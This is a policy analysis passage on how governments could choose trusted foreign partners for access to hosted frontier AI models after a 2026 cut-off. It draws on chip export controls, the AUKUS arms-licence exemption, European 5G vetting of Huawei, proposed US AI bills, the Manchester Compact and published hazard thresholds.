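Hosted AI fits half of this theory. A few labs under American law serve customers worldwide, and they can see what those customers ask and close their accounts. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies said the June order was "inaugurating an era" of using American AI as a weapon against allies. But a bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas it can use Qwen even if every other bank uses Claude. The labs' power over customers comes mainly from having better models, and they lead by a few months.

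American chip controls have been running longer than the schemes, so they offer a test of the theory. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Three years later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market for such chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. The controls directly caused some of that fall. The better evidence for the theory is from 2025, when the United States again allowed sales of a weaker Nvidia chip. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it because they had decided that dependence on American chips was a bigger problem than slower chips.

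But working around the chip controls has been slow and expensive for China, and after four years the controls still constrain it, though less than they did at first. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, fewer than the 300,000 American chips his department later approved for Qatar through 2028. In November 2026 BIS was still trying to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad, which they would have little reason to do if they had enough good chips of their own. China had also been funding a domestic chip industry since at least 2014, so it would have built some of this capacity without the controls.

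A choke point in hosted models should weaken faster than the one China faced, because customers can download a substitute today, while China had to build factories. But allies have much less reason than China to leave, because they lost Fable for only 18 days and depend on the United States for much besides AI.

Allies are more likely to keep buying and to prepare for the next cut-off. In the example above, a backup reduces the harm from suddenly losing access from 100 to 30. Threatening to cut off a customer with a backup then gives Washington less than a third as much leverage, although the customer may still pay Anthropic the same amount every month. American officials could lose most of their leverage without seeing any change in the labs' sales.

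## Earlier trusted-supplier schemes and proposals for published rules

Governments were choosing trusted partners and suppliers long before they did so for AI. Since September 2024, the United States has allowed British and Australian organisations on an approved list to receive much American military technology without a licence. European governments have argued since 2019 over whether the Chinese company Huawei can be a trusted supplier for 5G phone networks.

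### The AUKUS exemption from arms licences

American companies normally need a State Department licence to export weapons or related technical drawings and advice. In 2021 Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States formed AUKUS, a security partnership meant to let them develop submarines and other advanced weapons together. Licensing slowed that work, so in December 2023 Congress told the State Department to create an exemption for the two allies.

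Britain and Australia's exemption depended on a "positive certification", a State Department press release carried by Publicnow (2024) said. To get one, they needed arms-export laws similar to America's, according to *Four Defense Export Reforms for the United States* (Embree and Fein, 2026). Australia, for example, made it a crime to pass controlled technology to most foreigners without a permit, even inside Australia.

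The final version of the exemption is in the Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025). A transfer needs no licence if it meets these main conditions:

- The technology stays within the physical territory of the three countries.
- Everyone involved is a registered American company, a national government department, or an "Authorized User" in Britain or Australia.
- The item is not on the Excluded Technology List.
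- The value is below the level at which officials must notify Congress, and the deal does not involve making major military equipment abroad.

A British company that wants to become an Authorized User signs compliance terms, and the British government then starts the vetting. If any party to a deal is not on the list of Authorized Users, the deal loses the exemption, but the parties can still apply for an ordinary licence. Government departments qualify without being listed (DLA Piper, 2026).

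By December 2025 more than 700 British and Australian organisations had enrolled. The department also checked licence requests for the two countries against the excluded list and found that it would have barred about 18 percent from the exemption. The department processed those requests in 16.6 days on average. If all the other requests had qualified, the average wait across all requests would have been about three days.

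These figures show that the list is open to many organisations, but not how much they use it, since a company can enrol and never receive anything. The department expects far fewer licence applications, but its rule does not give the number or value of transfers made under the exemption.

The main complaint is about what the exemption leaves out. According to the National Law Review, the draft excluded every item covered by an international agreement on missile technology, including cruise missiles and many drones. The department later narrowed this exclusion, but Embree and Fein, who work at the conservative Heritage Foundation, argue that it still covers nearly all missile technology, which the allies need most. An AI scheme could have the same flaw if it excluded the models that allies asked for.

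### What AI could borrow from AUKUS

AUKUS enrolment already combines a list of countries with a list of organisations. The ally's government vets its own companies, and the United States agrees to the result. Nobody at Evian appears to have proposed combining the two kinds of list.

The State Department also answered objections to its rule one by one. It held two public comment periods, although the law let it skip them because the rule concerned foreign affairs. It accepted some objections. For example, it added a separate exemption for companies that wanted to support allied forces deployed outside the three countries. The Commerce Department could answer objections to its AI controls in the same way without revealing secrets.

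The scheme's terms for removing users from the list are weaker. One commenter asked the three governments to announce removals, and the department replied that companies are responsible for checking the list. The department also has a general power to suspend its arms-export rules without warning. An AI scheme that copied these terms would leave banks about as exposed to a sudden cut-off as they were in June 2026.

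The excluded list would need the most changes. The department promised to review it once a year for five years. That may be often enough for missiles, but new versions of Mythos came out every few months in 2026, so a list of named models would soon be out of date. A list of abilities, such as writing code that can successfully attack common software, would last longer.

Officials could reasonably admit AI partners after lighter checks than AUKUS requires, because a lab that hosts its model can watch how a partner uses it and close the account. The State Department can't take back a drawing once a British engineer has read it, so it has to be very sure of the engineer's employer beforehand. The checks on AI partners would also need to be lighter, because most AUKUS users are defence companies that are used to security vetting, while AI partners include hospitals and water companies that have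 never held a clearance.

AUKUS is also a warning about speed. The three countries announced the partnership in September 2021 and the exemption took effect three years later, for two of America's closest intelligence partners. One commenter recommended adding Canada to the new framework, but the department declined because Congress hadn't included it. (Canada has an older exemption of its own.)

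Embree and Fein want to extend the approach to more allies in three tiers, with renewal dates and continuous vetting. They propose six public criteria, including comparable export controls, strong cyber defences and progress towards spending 3.5 percent of GDP on defence. They would also disqualify countries for certain ties to America's adversaries, such as Huawei phone networks. The export-control and cyber-defence criteria would make sense for AI. Defence spending has little to do with whether a hospital can keep a login safe, and its inclusion shows how published criteria can still be used for bargaining.

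### How Europe vetted 5G suppliers

Huawei sold good 5G equipment at low prices, and by 2019 many European operators relied on it. The United States argued that Chinese law could force the company to spy on its customers or shut down their networks. Huawei denied that it would do either.

In May 2019, officials from more than 30 countries met in Prague and produced non-binding principles. They recommended that governments consider both a product's technical quality and its supplier's home country, including whether that country could pressure the supplier and whether it had signed agreements on cybersecurity and data protection. The principles did not name Huawei or China.

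The EU turned similar ideas into a "toolbox" in January 2020. Member states were to assess each supplier's risk, restrict high-risk suppliers, and keep them out of the most sensitive parts of the network. Operators were also to avoid depending on one supplier. The toolbox was a recommendation, so each government decided what to do about Huawei.

The results varied widely. Sweden barred Huawei from its 5G networks in October 2020. Germany did not reach an agreement with its operators until July 2024. They agreed to remove Chinese parts from the core of their networks by the end of 2026 and to replace certain Chinese management software elsewhere by the end of 2029. Strand Consult, a Danish consultancy, had estimated in 2022 that Chinese companies supplied 59 percent of Germany's 5G radio equipment. By June 2023, only ten of the 27 EU member states had used their powers to restrict or exclude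 high-risk suppliers. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed making such restrictions binding.

Britain reversed its decision to allow Huawei equipment in its 5G networks because of an American export control. In January 2020 the government had decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 percent of the outer parts of those networks. That May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British security officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for products built with substitute chips, and in July the government ordered operators to remove all Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027. The government expected this order and its earlier restrictions on Huawei to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

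### Fewer suppliers, and an argument about prices

Excluding Huawei and its smaller Chinese competitor ZTE left most European operators choosing between Ericsson and Nokia, with Samsung a distant third. Two of the toolbox's aims therefore conflicted, because operators that dropped a risky supplier found it harder to avoid depending on one of those that remained.

It is uncertain how much this raised prices. In 2019 the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, whose members included Huawei, forecast that a ban on Chinese suppliers would add €55 billion to the cost of 5G in Europe, about half of it because of weaker competition. Strand Consult, which favoured restrictions, estimated that replacing Chinese equipment would cost $3.5 billion. The two figures measure different things, and both organisations had taken a side.

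Prices are set in confidential contracts. In 2023 Ericsson and Nokia both announced thousands of job cuts as operators spent less, so Huawei's exclusion had not made them rich. But weak demand may have hidden the effect of a price increase, so the job cuts are only modest evidence that prices stayed low.

Small operators had the hardest time. The United States required subsidised carriers, many of them rural, to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment, and Congress set aside $1.9 billion to pay for it. The carriers' approved costs came to nearly $5 billion, and Congress did not cover the rest until December 2024.

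### What carries over from 5G to AI

The Prague principles apply almost unchanged to AI, including to labs outside China. The United States urged its allies to ask whether a foreign government could force Huawei to stop its service, and a European official who asks the same question about Anthropic would now have to answer yes.

Governments can also restrict AI suppliers by function, as several did with Huawei. They barred the company from the core of telecoms networks before barring it from the outer parts, because a fault in the core could affect every user. A government could bar a model it has doubts about from controlling a power grid but let an office use it to summarise documents. This would be more proportionate than Hegseth's attempt to stop every military contractor from dealing with Anthropic at all.

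Testing is harder to transfer to hosted AI models. From 2010 Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury, England, where British experts examined its products under government oversight. In 2019 the centre's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance, partly because the experts could not confirm that the software they had examined was the software running in British networks. A lab can change a hosted model at any time without sending anything to the customer. A government that approves a model therefore needs a promise that the lab will report changes, and some way to check that it does.

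The long deadlines make less sense for AI. Britain gave operators more than seven years because engineers had to climb masts and replace equipment that still worked. A software team can replace a model in days, though a hospital might need months. The 90 days' notice that the Commerce Department gave some data centres in its November chip rule would probably be enough for most customers.

A Huawei mast also keeps working for a while if Huawei stops supporting it, whereas a hosted model stops working as soon as its provider cuts off access. Phone networks have few suppliers because the equipment is hard to build, but a customer that loses a closed model can download an open-weight one. Excluding a lab should therefore raise prices less than excluding Huawei might have, except for work that only the best closed models can do.

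### Published criteria for partners

The most direct proposal for fixing the partner-selection process under Executive Order 14409 is Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), which recommends two changes. Liu objects that the director of the NSA both helps set the standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it, so no outsider would catch a mistake.

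The Pentagon would appoint federally funded research centres to assess the standards. These are non-profit organisations that do technical work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the AI labs. Government agencies with security clearances would still make the final decision, much as they do under FedRAMP.

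The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, would also publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. It would first consult the NSA and CISA. A community bank or water company could then use the criteria to argue that it qualifies, even if it wasn't already an OpenAI customer.

This would fix much of what went wrong when 20 companies received GPT-5.6 early. Officials could still reject a company, but only under a published rule. It might also help allies, since a Danish water company does the same job as one in Ohio, but only if NIST allowed foreign organisations to apply.

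The research centres are a less complete answer because, although they are independent of the labs, the government pays them, and the government made the most disputed decisions in 2026. One of the centres Liu names, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, works for the NSA. It might catch a technical error, but it would be in a poor position to tell the NSA that a decision was unfair.

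Neither change would have stopped the June order, because the Commerce Department acted under export control law. Better criteria under the executive order would not change that power.

### Three bills on release and approval

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress for regulating frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

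Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a lab releases an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues say the approval requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations, but sets no binding federal safety standards. The original July version varied duties by the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Scaling duties this way would help small labs, provided that a small lab with a very capable model still faced some review.

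The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI labs to test models before anyone, including the lab's own staff, uses them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The bills would improve on the government's approach in the summer of 2026 mainly by treating labs alike. That summer, OpenAI received a request and Anthropic received an order, while under MONITOR both would need the same approval. An explicit power to block a model would also give officials less reason to stretch export law. A domestic halt applies to everyone, so a lab wouldn't have to work out which of its users were Canadian.

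But all three bills concern whether a lab may release a model, while the allies' problem is who gets access first and who can lose it. None of the three is known to contain criteria for trusted partners or promises to foreign customers. Unless the final text limited the department's export powers, officials could approve a model under MONITOR and soon afterwards restrict it to Americans.

Timing is another weakness. All three bills face the same early January deadline as the Remote Access Security Act, and Democrats will control the next Congress. The SAFE draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months, so the government could stop a model well before it had published the standards for doing so. A lab that finishes a flagship model every 120 days would release four or five in those 18 months.

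The White House is already moving towards outside checks without a new law. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force, which deals with advanced AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### The Manchester Compact and shared tests

In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham proposes that countries agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The compact would aim to keep people in control of AI, have developers report risks and incidents quickly, let independent experts check how developers manage the risks, and make AI serve the public while keeping it out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

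The third aim matters most for access, because independent experts can't check a model without access to it. Britain could cite a signed promise of such access if Washington again asked labs to keep models from AISI. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which could help allies that have no testers of their own. The Compact as announced has no rule on access for foreign banks or hospitals.

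International agreement will be hard to reach. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says the effort needs both the United States and China. In September 2026 all the G20 members backed the American preference for existing regulators over new ones, though they still disagreed about safety and oversight, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain plans to seek international agreement before it passes its own AI law. If the talks fail, Britain could end up with neither an agreement nor a law.

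A smaller group of allies could instead agree to accept one another's tests, which could save months. If five governments each reviewed a model for 30 days, one after another, the reviews would take 150 days, and the lab would have a newer model ready before they finished.

Under an arrangement called the Common Criteria, about 30 countries already accept security certificates for ordinary IT products, such as firewalls, that were tested in another member country. In 2014 the members limited this acceptance mostly to basic levels of testing and to products with a shared, detailed standard, because they didn't fully trust one another's deeper evaluations. Each certificate also covers only one version of a product. Both limits would be a serious problem for AI, where deeper tests matter most and versions change every few months.

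Governments would also have to agree on how to test. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a joint trial on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. The countries that signed the Paris declaration in November 2026 have promised a common framework for evaluation, but the United States did not sign. Allies could sensibly begin with open-weight models, which they can test without permission, and ask the United States to accept their results once the methods match.

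### Publishing a threshold without publishing the test

Any scheme with published criteria must address the security objection that labs could aim just below the published thresholds and hostile governments could learn from them. The danger is greatest if officials publish the test questions and the passing score.

Biosafety levels tell a laboratory which precautions to take with a dangerous germ without explaining how to make it more dangerous. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes similar hazard levels for AI, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Within six months, the government would publish the levels and the safeguards each one requires.

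AUKUS suggests that the United States can accept this kind of openness. Its public list of excluded technologies includes classified equipment designed for operations against satellites. The list shows that this category exists and needs a licence, but not how the equipment works.

A threshold can also be based on harm instead of ability. Anthropic has privately offered Congress a draft bill under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Such a threshold could be published without revealing anything about the tests. On Anthropic's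 account of the June bypass, Fable would not have come close to meeting this threshold.

That is also a reason for caution, since Anthropic would benefit from a high threshold. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. A risk may be hard to call "imminent" until it is too late. Officials could use a lower published threshold to start a review or a partner-only period, and a higher one to take a model away from customers who already depend on it.

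A reasonable compromise would be to publish the hazard levels, required safeguards, partner criteria and time limits, but keep the test questions and exact scores secret. Each lab would learn its own result, and outside experts with security clearances would check the secret questions and scores. A lab could still try to stay just below a level, but it wouldn't know the exact cutoff.

The table lists possible sources for each part of such a scheme. Appeals have the weakest precedent. Huawei challenged its exclusion in the Swedish courts and lost, but the case took until 2022, which is far too slow for a model that customers will replace within months.

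| Design choice | Precedent or proposal | What it could look like for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | AUKUS conditions; the Federation of American Scientists' plan for NIST | Public tests of what a partner does and how it protects its account, open to allied organisations |
| Reasons given | Britain's 2021 telecoms security law, which requires reasons for designating a supplier unless they would harm national security | A short written reason for each refusal or removal, with secret details left out |
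| Appeal | Swedish court review of Huawei's exclusion | A cleared panel that decides within days, with courts available afterwards |
| Notice before withdrawal | Britain's deadline for removing Huawei; the 90 days in the November chip rule | About 90 days for existing customers, except in an emergency |
| Equal treatment of labs | The single approval process in the MONITOR Act | The same test for every model with similar abilities before officials restrict one |
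| Entry for small firms | Duties by developer size in the original FRONTIER Act; American funds for rural carriers | Lighter paperwork for small labs, and direct applications from small partners |
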